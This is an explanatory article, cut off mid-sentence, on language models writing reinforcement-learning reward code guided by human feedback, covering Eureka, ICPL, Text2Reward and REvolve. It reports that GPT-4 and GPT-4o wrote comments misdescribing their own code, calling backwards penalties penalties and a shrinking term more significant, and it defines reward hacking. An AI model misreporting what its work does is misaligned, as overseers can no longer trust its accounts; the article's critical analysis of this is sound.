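# Using human feedback to guide reward functions written by language models

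## Reward functions, human feedback and language models that write code

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each step the program receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots. The rewards come from a reward function, a rule that scores what the program does. Most tasks outside benchmarks don't come with a ready-made reward function.

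Engineers usually write a reward function by hand and revise it until the behaviour looks right. They can also train a neural network to predict which behaviour people prefer and use its predictions as the reward, as the developers of ChatGPT did. Since 2023 researchers have combined these approaches by having a large language model write the reward function as computer code. People guide the model through its prompt, with a starting reward function, a comment on the behaviour they saw, or a choice between videos. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used this method with GPT-4 and simulated robots. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) relied on choices between videos. Neither team changed the language model's weights, the internal numbers that training normally adjusts.

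### Agent, policy and reward

In one of the tasks Ma and colleagues used, a humanoid robot in a physics simulator has to run as fast as possible. The agent is the program that controls the robot's body. At every step it receives the state, a description of the situation, which for this robot is a list of 108 numbers. It responds with an action, 21 numbers that drive the joints. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights.

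The reward function takes the state and the action and returns a single number. For the running task the simplest choice is forward speed, so that a step at two metres per second earns 2 points and a step spent standing still earns nothing. Training aims at the total over time, which means that a crouch worth nothing now can pay off if a faster stride follows. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of

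r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point earned a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today.

A reward based only on forward speed has no term for wasted energy or for a gait that looks human, and it penalises a fall only through the speed lost afterwards. A policy can therefore score well with an ugly, flailing run. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

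The reward function is distinct from the task score, a separate measure of success that researchers use to judge the finished policy (some papers call it the fitness function). For the humanoid, the two are nearly the same, because the task score is the distance gained from one step to the next. Many tasks only have a yes-or-no score. In another task from Ma and colleagues, two simulated hands must take the cap off a pen, and the score is 1 if the cap and pen are far enough apart and 0 otherwise.

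Using that score directly as the reward function would give a sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere. An untrained policy almost never separates the pen, so nearly every attempt scores zero and the learning algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from an attempt that was far off. Engineers therefore tend to write a shaped reward, which gives credit for partial progress. It might give a little for fingertips close to the cap, a little more for a grip on it, and more again as the parts separate. Each of these terms is a guess about what leads to success, and someone has to choose a weight for each.

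### Why reward functions are hard to write

People mostly choose a reward function's terms and weights by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. Ma and colleagues cite this survey to motivate their work and add that 89% of respondents called the resulting rewards sub-optimal. The 89% cannot refer to all 24 people, since 21 of them would be 87.5% and 22 would be 92%, so it presumably refers to a smaller group. Because the sample is small, the survey is better read as a description of common practice than as a precise estimate.

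A separate experiment by Booth and colleagues is more telling because they watched people design reward functions. They gave 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning an hour to teach an agent a toy task on a small grid. The agent lives for 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance per step. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

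More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least some placements of food and water, the best policy under it did worse than the best policy under the true score. One participant ranked the agent's four possible states from best to worst and assigned rewards to match: 1.0 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1.0 for hungry and thirsty. With these rewards, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking forever, because each step there earns 0.3, while walking to the food risks thirst and a penalty.

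The ranking was sensible, but it was a mistake to treat the reward as a grade for each situation, because the algorithm adds the grades up. At some point, 83% of participants reasoned in a similar way, and only 30% commented on how rewards accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also found that participants tuned their reward functions to one algorithm without noticing. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier version that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. One discarded version reached a cumulative task score of about 138,000 under one of these algorithms, while the version submitted in its place reached about 1,000.

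It is debatable how far this generalises. Seventeen of the 30 "experts" were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, and the sessions lasted only an hour, much less time than a research project. On the other hand, the task had only four numbers to set, and 97% of participants shaped their rewards even though every available algorithm could have learned the task from the sparse reward alone. There are many more ways to make a mistake in a reward function for a pair of simulated hands.

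### The reward design problem

A formal statement makes clear what a good reward function is good for. Ma and colleagues take theirs from earlier work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. A reward design problem has four parts:

- M, a world model: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule for how an action changes the state.
- 𝓡, a space of reward functions to choose from.
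- A, a learning algorithm that takes a reward function R and returns a policy A(R) trained to maximise it in this world.
- F, a task score that gives a number to any finished policy.

The aim is to find the reward function R in 𝓡 that maximizes F(A(R)), the task score of the policy trained with R. When a language model writes the reward function, the world model and the reward function are both code, and the task is given as a sentence in plain language. Ma and colleagues call this version the reward generation problem.

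Under this definition, the designer can use F only by submitting policies to it, so evaluating a reward function normally requires a full training run. The search therefore takes a lot of computation, whoever or whatever proposes the candidates. How good a reward function is also depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents with the same four reward values and changed only the discount factor. The average cumulative task score was between 5,000 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. A shaped reward also need not beat the task score itself. In one of their comparisons between two algorithms, the plain task score was the best reward function for both.

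Some goals have no task score F. Nobody has a formula for whether a humanoid jumps the way a person does, though most people can watch two videos and say which jump looks more human. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the task score with a set of preferences over trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of behaviour. The aim is then to find the reward function whose trained policy best agrees with these preferences. If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, a policy agrees with that preference when it is more likely to produce A than B. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the world then moves to the next state.

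The set of preferences grows as the work proceeds, because people can only compare behaviour that some policy has already produced. Each comparison of two behaviours by a person is a preference query. Queries are easy to answer but provide little information. An answer shows which behaviour the person prefers but not by how much, and the person still picks one when both are hopeless attempts at a jump. Such a method is also hard to check, because without a task score nobody can compute how close the final policy is to the best one. Researchers therefore often test on tasks with a known score and let a program choose whichever behaviour scores higher. These simulated preferences stand in for a person's choices but lack human errors and changes of mind.

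### Standard RLHF

The established way to turn preferences into a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots, years before its use on chatbots. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator, and people compare pairs of short video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. They choose the better clip, call the two equal, or decline to judge.
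2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward that the model predicts.

All three processes run at the same time, so new behaviour leads to new comparisons, which correct the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that this continual feedback kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

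The link between a choice and a number is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the total reward that the model assigns to clip A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A difference of 3 would make it 95%, and equal totals give 50%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. If the person picks B, the update lowers A's total and raises B's.

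Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both clips' rewards changes no prediction, and the comparisons can never establish an absolute level of reward. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that a person responds at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the gap.

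Developers train chatbots with the same method. In the now standard sequence, as Chi and colleagues describe it, they first fine-tune a language model on examples. They then collect comparisons between two answers to the same prompt and use them to fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, subtracting a penalty based on how much the probabilities of its answers have changed since the start of this stage. The language model is itself the policy here, so human feedback changes its weights.

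### What "without updating the model's weights" means

In the newer methods, the language model has a different role. Given a description of the task and the simulator's variables, it writes a reward function as code. When a person comments on the resulting behaviour or picks a favourite video, that judgement goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The model then writes different code because the prompt has changed. This is in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so none of the feedback remains in the model once the prompt is cleared.

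Ma and colleagues describe their use of human input as "gradient-free" and "without model updating", but both phrases apply only to the language model that writes the reward functions. Each reward function must still be used to train a policy, a neural network that controls the robot's movements. That training uses gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's weights, each in the direction that improves the objective. In a full experiment, Yu and colleagues generate six reward functions in each of five rounds and so train 30 policies, which takes somewhat less than a day on a single high-end graphics processor.

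| | RLHF for robots and games | RLHF for chatbots | Language model as reward writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What human feedback changes first | Weights of a reward model | Weights of a reward model | Text in the language model's prompt |
| Form of the reward | Neural network | Neural network | Program code |
| Policy that training adjusts | Control network | The language model | Control network, under each new reward |
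| Role of the language model | None | It is the policy | It writes the reward; its weights stay fixed |

A person's remark therefore affects the robot only indirectly. The language model has to interpret it correctly and express it in the simulator's variables, and the learning algorithm then has to find behaviour that earns the new reward. A failure at any of these steps can keep the remark from having its intended effect. Because the language model's weights stay fixed, the result also depends heavily on which model is used. Ma and colleagues used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and Yu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2026, report results with a June 2023 version.

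## How a language model writes and revises a reward function

Ma and colleagues built Eureka to run without human input. GPT-4 writes reward functions, and a learning algorithm trains a policy with each one. GPT-4 then receives a text summary of the training and writes new reward functions. Human input can replace or supplement one part of this process.

### The Eureka loop

The first prompt contains a one-sentence description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and source code from the simulator. A script extracts only the part of the code that computes the agent's observations, which keeps the prompt short and leaves out the simulator's inner workings. For the humanoid, this part includes variables for the torso's position, rotation and velocity, the angle and speed of each joint, and the force sensor readings. The reward function may use only variables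 that appear in the environment code. The rest of the prompt gives general advice on reward design and format, with no hints about the task and no example reward function.

One round of the loop then goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each independently, from the same prompt.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO trains one policy under each reward function that runs without an error.
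3. The system computes the task score of every policy and keeps the reward function behind the best one.
4. A script turns the training records for that reward function into a text summary, the reward reflection.
5. The winning code and its reflection go into the prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions.

Sampling reward functions in batches protects against code that crashes. If each had a 70% chance of failing to run, all 16 in a batch would fail only about once in 300 rounds. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first batch had at least one that ran.

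Each search lasted five rounds, and the team ran five separate searches per task because a single search can get stuck on a mediocre idea. This required up to 80 training runs per search and 400 per task. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

Each candidate reward function gets only one training run. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal from run to run, so a mediocre candidate can win its round by luck. For the final comparisons, the team therefore trained five new policies with the chosen reward function and averaged their scores.

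Each new prompt contains only the original instructions, the latest winner and the latest reflection. Ma and colleagues report that this works well in practice, and it keeps the prompt within the length GPT-4 could handle. But GPT-4 then has no record of a term it tried two rounds earlier, or of why it dropped that term. Each round also builds on the previous round's winner, even if an earlier winner scored higher. A bad round can therefore send the rest of the search in a worse direction, although the system still keeps the best reward function found so far.

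### Reward reflection

A task score measures how well a policy did but doesn't show which parts of the reward function helped or hurt. The prompt therefore requires every reward function to return each of its components along with the total. The script records the components at regular intervals during training, and the reflection lists these values next to the task score.

A second reason to track components is that a reward function's quality depends on the learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found. Reading the code is not enough to predict what a given algorithm will do with each term, but the training record shows what it did.

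Ma and colleagues print the reflection from one round of the humanoid task. The reward function had two components, e raised to the power of the forward speed and e raised to the power of the torso's height. The second was meant to keep the robot upright. These are some of the values that went back to GPT-4:

| | 1st checkpoint | 4th | 7th | 10th | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 | 235.50 |
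| Posture component | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Task score | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 | 3.79 |

The prompt also contains rules for reading such numbers. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes, training has failed to improve it, and GPT-4 should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. If a component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it.

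In this case GPT-4 identified the flat posture component. The new code divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and it added a penalty for energetic movements. At 5 metres per second, the speed component fell from about 148 to 2.7. For a torso 1.2 metres up, the posture component fell from 3.3 to 1.1. The speed component therefore went from about 45 times as large as the posture component to between two and three times as large. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37 in the next round.

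### Three kinds of edit

A figure in the same paper shows how much such revisions can change a reward function. In the task, a simulated hand must turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first reward function had one term for the rotation and one for the distance between the fingertips and the object.

The smallest edit changes a constant. The revision changed the rotation term from e^(−20d) to e^(−30d), where d measures how far the object is from the target orientation. At d = 0.05, this lowers the reward from 0.37 to 0.22, so the policy has to turn the object more precisely to get the same reward.

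Another edit changes the form of a term. The first version added the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip directly to the reward. As printed, this term has the wrong sign, because it rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. The revision uses e^(−10 × distance), limited to the range from 0 to 1, which is highest when a fingertip is at the object.

The revision also adds a penalty term for spinning the object too fast, and it gives the three terms weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. According to Ma and colleagues, earlier automatic searches for reward functions could only adjust a template's parameters. Those searches could have changed the 20 to a 30 but could not have made the other two edits.

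The spin penalty also shows that the explanations accompanying the code can be wrong. In a full example for the same task, GPT-4 wrote that its new term "applies a penalty for large angular velocities". But the code subtracts e^(−10 × (spin − 5)) whenever the spin exceeds 5, so above that threshold, faster spinning is penalized less. The penalty is nearly 1 point per step just above the threshold, 0.007 at a spin of 5.5, and practically zero at 6.

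The score still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43. That might be luck, since each candidate had only one training run and the loop kept the best of 16, or the odd penalty might have helped in an unintended way. The loop selects candidates by task score alone, and no step checks that a term matches GPT-4's description of it.

### Two other designs

Eureka lets the language model choose the structure of the reward function. A few months earlier, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had given GPT-4 much less freedom. (This was a Google DeepMind team, not the Yu and colleagues behind ICPL.) Their system calls GPT-4 twice. In the first call, GPT-4 uses the user's instruction to fill in a form describing a robot's movement, with blanks for details such as the torso's height and tilt and how far each foot should lift. In the second, it translates the completed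 form into calls to ready-made functions, which set the parameters of reward terms that engineers wrote in advance.

Each of these terms measures the gap between a current value and a target. The total is

R = −(w₁·n(r₁) + w₂·n(r₂) + …)

where r₁ is the first gap, w₁ its weight, and n a function that turns a gap into a cost of zero or more, here by squaring it. For the torso's height, the gap is h − ψ, with h the current height and ψ the target. The prompt mentions that the four-legged robot is about 0.3 metres high on all fours and 0.65 metres high when upright. For an instruction to stand on two feet, GPT-4 can therefore set ψ to 0.65. A robot still on all fours has a gap of −0.35 and, with a weight of 1, pays a cost of about 0.12.

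Unlike the other systems, Language to Rewards trains no policy. At every step, a planner works out a short sequence of actions that should earn the most reward and carries out only the first. The user sees the result at once instead of waiting for a training run.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues tested it on nine tasks for the four-legged robot and eight for a robot arm with a hand, sampling ten answers from GPT-4 for each task. The system solved about 90% of the tasks. A baseline in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movements in sequence, such as walking or closing the hand, solved 50%. Without the form, GPT-4's reward for opening a drawer often included a term for the open drawer but none for bringing the hand to the handle.

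*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the entire reward function, as Eureka does, but experts first describe the environment by hand as a compact set of Python classes, for example a chair with a position and a surface made of points. Free-form code can include conditions that a fixed sum of gaps can't, as the paper's sample code for pushing a chair shows. The code subtracts the distance between the robot's gripper and the chair from the reward. It then adds 2 if the chair leans by less than 36 degrees and the gripper is close, or subtracts 5 if the chair leans further.

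Text2Reward runs the code GPT-4 writes and sends any error messages back to GPT-4 until the errors are gone, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. Any revision after training depends on a person's feedback, because Text2Reward doesn't train a batch of candidates and pick the best, or give GPT-4 a reward reflection. In some experiments, the prompt also included the reward code for the most similar other task as an example.

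### How well the automatic systems did

Xie and colleagues compared their generated code with expert-written reward functions on 17 manipulation tasks, using the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and no human feedback. The generated code matched or beat the expert code in both success rate and learning speed on 13 of the 17 tasks, and on four it was better on one of these measures. The test was fairly demanding because they had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit the expert code.

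One of the wins, on a door-opening task, came because the generated code left out the last stage of the expert version, in which the robot steadies the door. That made the task easier to learn, and the robot finished it in a slightly different way. A generated reward function can therefore beat an expert one on the benchmark's success rate by requiring less of the robot.

The worked example in the prompt helped on most tasks. GPT-4 tended to use conditions in the code to divide a task into stages such as approach, grasp and lift when the prompt included the example, and mostly added the stage rewards together when it didn't. On the door-opening task, though, the code written with the example did worse because it didn't reward the change in the door's position.

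Text2Reward also produced six movements that had no expert reward function, including a backflip for a one-legged robot and a leg wave for a four-legged one. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100% over 100 attempts at each movement. The authors judged success by watching the videos and agreeing on a verdict, so these figures are less independent than a computed score. Policies for picking up and stacking cubes also worked on a real robot arm.

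Ma and colleagues ran a larger test of Eureka, with 29 simulated tasks and ten different robots. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, a simulator by NVIDIA, and 20 from Dexterity, a benchmark for two simulated hands. They compared Eureka's reward functions with those written by the benchmarks' designers. Both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so that data is unlikely to include much about them.

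According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks. In the body of the paper, Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward functions on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the abstract's figure includes ties.

The other headline figure is an average normalised improvement of 52%. To compare tasks with different units, Ma and colleagues computed

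(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

where each name stands for the task score of policies trained with that reward, and Sparse means training on the task score itself. If Sparse reaches 2, the human reward function 6 and Eureka 8, the result is 6/4 = 1.5, a gain of 50% over the human one.

Before averaging, the team limited each task's result to the range from 0 to 3. The upper limit is sensible because one of Eureka's reward functions for opening a cabinet scored 11.98, and leaving one such score uncapped would raise an average over 29 tasks by 0.3. The lower limit favours Eureka, since a task on which it did worse than Sparse counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

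These results support the claim that GPT-4 with a large search can beat published reward functions on their own benchmarks, but they don't show that it designs rewards better than an expert who has the same computer for the same time. Eureka could use 400 training runs per task, and it selected its final reward function using the same score that decided the comparison. Nobody gave the human designers the same number of runs and told them to maximise that score. Eureka was also at a disadvantage, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human reward functions.

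Two further experiments tested whether the feedback in the loop improved the results. In one, Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 reward functions with an open-loop baseline of 32 reward functions sampled at once without feedback. The two rounds gave better results on both benchmarks. This is good evidence that revision works better than sampling alone, though only when the total is 32 reward functions, and a full search uses 80.

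In the other experiment, the team removed the component values from the reflection and left only the task score. The average normalised score on the nine Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on tasks that had more variables. This figure is an average over the separate searches, so it measures how much reflection helps a typical search. It can't simply be subtracted from the gain in the main results, because those use the best search for each task.

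Free-form code also did better than templates. Ma and colleagues built a version of Language to Rewards for their tasks and gave it components of the human reward functions as building blocks. It did about as well as free-form code on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on two-handed tasks. A policy trained with one of its reward functions for pouring from a kettle succeeded 7% of the time. Xie and colleagues also built a version, which was effective on only two tasks from one of their benchmarks. It treated each object as a single point, which poorly describes objects such as office chairs. Both teams trained policies instead of using the planner for which Language to Rewards was designed, so the comparisons are stronger evidence against fixed reward terms in reinforcement learning than against the original system.

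When the team computed Eureka's rewards and the human-written ones over the same training data, most pairs were weakly correlated and a few were negatively correlated. One reward function for the hand task had a correlation of −0.26 with the human version and a normalised score of 1.45. Eureka also helped a simulated hand learn a new skill, spinning a pen between its fingers. The team first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then used the same reward function to train it further on the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. A policy trained on the spin from scratch couldn't complete one turn.

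This work dates from 2023. Eureka scored lower with the weaker GPT-3.5 but still matched or beat the human reward functions on most Isaac tasks. More recently, *RF-Agent* (2026) reran Eureka with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and *MLREF* (2026) used it as a baseline, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the rewards.

### Aims without a task score

Eureka needs the task score to pick the best reward function in each round and the final one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine a reward function but can't define what good performance is. A stronger language model would not remove the problem, because Eureka would still keep whichever run scored highest, even if the resulting behavior looked unnatural.

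Ma and colleagues give "running with natural gait" as an aim that is hard to express as a task score. To get a more natural run, they replaced the automatic reflection with a person's written remarks. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues consider "walk gracefully" hard even to describe in words, and suggest that users might show the system a video instead.

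## Four ways human input enters the loop

The point at which a person enters the loop determines how much of their judgement reaches the reward writer, the language model that writes the code. Researchers have used four main channels:

| Channel | What the person sees | What the person supplies | What enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reward | The task and the simulator's variables | A reward function in code | That code and a summary of its training |
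| Textual correction | Video of a trained policy | A remark in plain words | The last reward function and the remark |
| Best and worst | Videos of six policies | The numbers of two videos | The code behind both videos and training records |
| Pairwise ranking | Two videos at a time | A winner or a tie, and ticked boxes | Code of selected reward functions, their ratings, training records and the ticked items as text |

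### A human-written starting reward

Ma and colleagues also start the Eureka loop with a human-written reward function instead of GPT-4's first attempt. GPT-4 revises the human code as it would its own best reward function, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

The human code has to run, but it can contain mistakes like those in the experiment by Booth and colleagues. It is only a starting point, since GPT-4 can repair it and the task score still determines the winner of every round.

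For the same reason, the channel can't preserve an aim that the task score leaves out. Suppose an engineer includes a penalty for strain on the joints, but the task score measures only speed. If a revision without the penalty produces faster movement, the loop will keep that revision. The penalty then disappears from the prompt, since each new prompt contains only the latest winning reward function.

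The engineer's reasons can also get lost. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) includes an expert reward function for a running humanoid. It gives about 3.1 points for each metre per second of forward speed and 15 points for every step with the torso at a healthy height, and it subtracts a small penalty for large actions. An episode ends when the robot falls, so the height bonus would be 15 at nearly every checkpoint. Under Eureka's rule for components whose values barely change, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it.

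The bonus adds up for as long as the robot stays upright. Before discounting, a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 15,000 points from it, while one that falls after 100 steps collects 1,500. A comment in the code could explain this to GPT-4, but from the recorded values, the term would appear to do nothing.

### A remark in place of the reward reflection

A person can give a textual correction without writing code. They watch a video of the trained policy and describe what is wrong or what they would like instead. Their remark replaces the reward reflection in the prompt, which also includes the reward function that produced the behaviour. GPT-4 then revises the code. Ma and colleagues used textual corrections for the natural running gait, and Text2Reward uses them for all its revisions after training.

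A person may dislike a four-legged robot's gait without being able to describe the fault in writing. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) points out that most people can't tell pacing from trotting and don't know what different step frequencies look like.

Replacing the reflection with a person's remark also removes the numbers. In the humanoid example from Eureka, GPT-4 identified the useless posture term because its values stayed flat. A person watching the video sees only that the robot runs badly. GPT-4 never sees the video, so if it receives only the remark, it has a description of the problem but no record of which term failed. The remark also has to correspond to something the simulator measures. "Lift the knees higher" refers to joint angles, but GPT-4 has to work out which variables "look more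 relaxed" involves.

A remark about one video also doesn't show whether the policy is better than the previous one. Without a task score, someone has to judge that, which is laborious with 16 candidates per round. Text2Reward avoids the problem by writing a single reward function per round, but this makes its search much narrower.

### Choosing the best and the worst video

ICPL, short for In-Context Preference Learning, is built around that judgement. Yu and colleagues call the number of reward functions per round K and the number of rounds N, and they use K = 6 and N = 5. Each round works as follows:

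1. The language model writes six reward functions. If any of them fails to run, the system requests replacements until all six work.
2. PPO, the learning algorithm that Eureka also uses, trains a policy with each reward function, and the system renders a video of each policy.
3. A person compares the videos with the task description and types in the numbers of the best one and the worst one.
4. The system turns this choice into a new prompt, from which the model writes the next six reward functions.

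After the fifth round, the person chooses the overall winner from the five videos they had marked as best.

The prompt contains much more than the choice. Yu and colleagues print it in an appendix, and it has four parts:

- The code of the chosen and the rejected reward function, labelled as a good and a bad example. The instructions are to modify the good one and not to build on the bad one.
- The values of every component of both functions, recorded at intervals during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum.
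- The same kind of record, called a reward trace, for the chosen reward function of every earlier round.
- A summary of how the code changed from each round's chosen function to the next. A second language model writes it from the task description and the two pieces of code.

The last two parts give the model a history, which Eureka lacks. If the model added a term in round two and removed it in round three, the summaries show it. The prompt never includes a task score. When Yu and colleagues use a known score to simulate the person, that score only determines which two reward functions get the labels.

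To compare ICPL with other methods, Yu and colleagues count preference queries. Finding the best of six videos takes 5 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one video. Finding the worst of the remaining five takes 4. That makes 9 per round and 45 over five rounds. Choosing the overall winner from five videos takes another 4, which brings the total to 49. In general,

Q = N × [(K − 1) + (K − 2)] + (N − 1) = 2(K − 1)N − 1

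and with K = 6 and N = 5 this gives 2 × 5 × 5 − 1 = 49.

This measures effort rather than recording what people do. A participant watches six videos and types two numbers, so a full experiment takes 11 typed answers. Fewer than 49 comparisons would also be enough. A person could compare the six videos in three pairs, then find the best of the three winners and the worst of the three losers. That takes 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 comparisons per round, or 39 in all.

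Choosing the best and worst of six videos allows 6 × 5 = 30 possible answers in a round, about as many as five yes-or-no questions can distinguish. Each answer establishes nine preferences: the best video beats the five others, and each of the four in the middle beats the worst. But the prompt includes the reward code behind only the best and worst videos, so the language model receives just one of these preferences, that the chosen policy beat the rejected one.

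Until the very end, the person also compares videos only within a round. In one trial on the humanoid running task, with GPT-4o as the reward writer, the volunteer's choices had task scores of 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98. The fourth choice scored lower than the third, but the volunteer didn't compare the two at that point. The prompt also describes each round's choice as good, so the model had no direct sign that its latest change had made the result worse.

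The code from this trial contains a fault that none of the videos could have revealed. The reward function chosen in the first round had terms that GPT-4o labelled as penalties for high force, unnatural joint positions and large actions. Each had the form

− 0.01 × e^(−x)

where x is the amount of force, say. The more force the robot uses, the smaller the deduction, so the penalty works backwards. This is the same kind of mistake as the spin penalty in Eureka's code for the simulated hand.

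The term was also far too small to matter. It could never lower the reward by more than 0.01 points per step, while running at 4.5 metres per second earned about 89. In the second round, GPT-4o replaced e^(−x) with e^(−x/0.1), which made the term even smaller. At x = 1, the exponential falls from 0.37 to 0.00005, yet GPT-4o wrote in the code that the change would make the term more significant. It kept adjusting these constants in later rounds, and the function chosen in the fifth round still had the wrong sign.

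The volunteer was right to choose the best video. But anyone who chooses a video for the behaviour it shows also approves every line of the code behind that behaviour, including lines that had no effect.

### One fault, corrected in two ways

A made-up example shows how a remark and a choice differ. Suppose a humanoid can either sprint at 6 metres per second, bent forward with its arms flailing, or run upright at 5 metres per second with its arms still, and has no other way to run. The sprint scores 0.6 for uprightness and 10 for effort, and the upright run scores 1 for uprightness and 5 for effort. Reward function A is the speed, so the sprint earns 6 points per step, the upright run earns 5, and training produces the sprint.

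With textual correction, a person watches the sprint and writes, "It leans too far forward." The reward writer receives A and this remark, and it adds a term for uprightness with some weight w. If it chooses w = 1, the sprint earns 6 + 0.6 = 6.6 and the upright run earns 5 + 1 = 6, so the robot still leans. The upright run wins only when

5 + w > 6 + 0.6w, that is, when w > 2.5.

The remark identified the fault exactly but contained nothing about the weight. The person may have to repeat it, or say "much more upright", before anything changes.

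Now suppose the person chooses between videos instead, and one of the six comes from reward function B:

B = speed + 3 × uprightness − 0.1 × effort

Under B, the upright run earns 5 + 3 − 0.5 = 7.5 and the sprint earns 6 + 1.8 − 1 = 6.8, so training produces the upright run. The person marks B's video as the best and A's as the worst. The reward writer receives both pieces of code with their labels, but the code differs in two terms. The person may have cared about the posture or the arms, or may have liked the slower pace. The reward writer has to guess which term to strengthen and may need several more rounds to find out.

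The choice does have an advantage over the remark, because the person has already seen B's weights produce an upright run. But if all six policies in the batch had sprinted, the person could only have picked the least bad sprint, whereas a remark can ask for behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They report that results depend on how varied the first reward functions are, and suggest letting participants explain their choices in words.

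### Ranking a population of reward functions

Hazra and colleagues combine choices with a limited form of explanation. Their system, REvolve, keeps a population of reward functions, and people's comparisons determine which ones survive and which ones the language model, GPT-4 Turbo, uses to write new ones. They apply it to a simulated car, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door.

An evaluator watches two 30- to 40-second videos, picks the better one or declares a tie, and ticks boxes to mark which aspects of the behaviour are satisfactory and which need improvement. Ten evaluators each judge 20 pairs per generation, so seven generations take 10 × 20 × 7 = 1,400 comparisons. Each generation has 16 new policies, which works out to 12.5 comparisons per policy, compared with about 1.6 (49/30) in ICPL. Each evaluator watches a little over 20 minutes of video per generation.

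The system turns the comparisons into ratings with the Elo formula from chess. Every policy starts at 1500. When policy A meets policy B, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

and afterwards A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two new policies, E is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. If a policy rated 1400 beats one rated 1600, its expected result was only 0.24 and it gains 24 points. Had the favourite won, it would have gained only 8.

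Apart from the scale, this is the Bradley-Terry model from standard RLHF. A policy can train against an RLHF reward model because the model can score any clip, including behaviour that nobody has judged. An Elo rating, however, applies only to a policy that people have watched, so REvolve still needs the code to supply the reward during training and uses the ratings only to decide what happens to the code afterwards.

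Hazra and colleagues divide the population into 13 groups, which they call islands, to stop one early success from taking over. To create each new reward function, the system:

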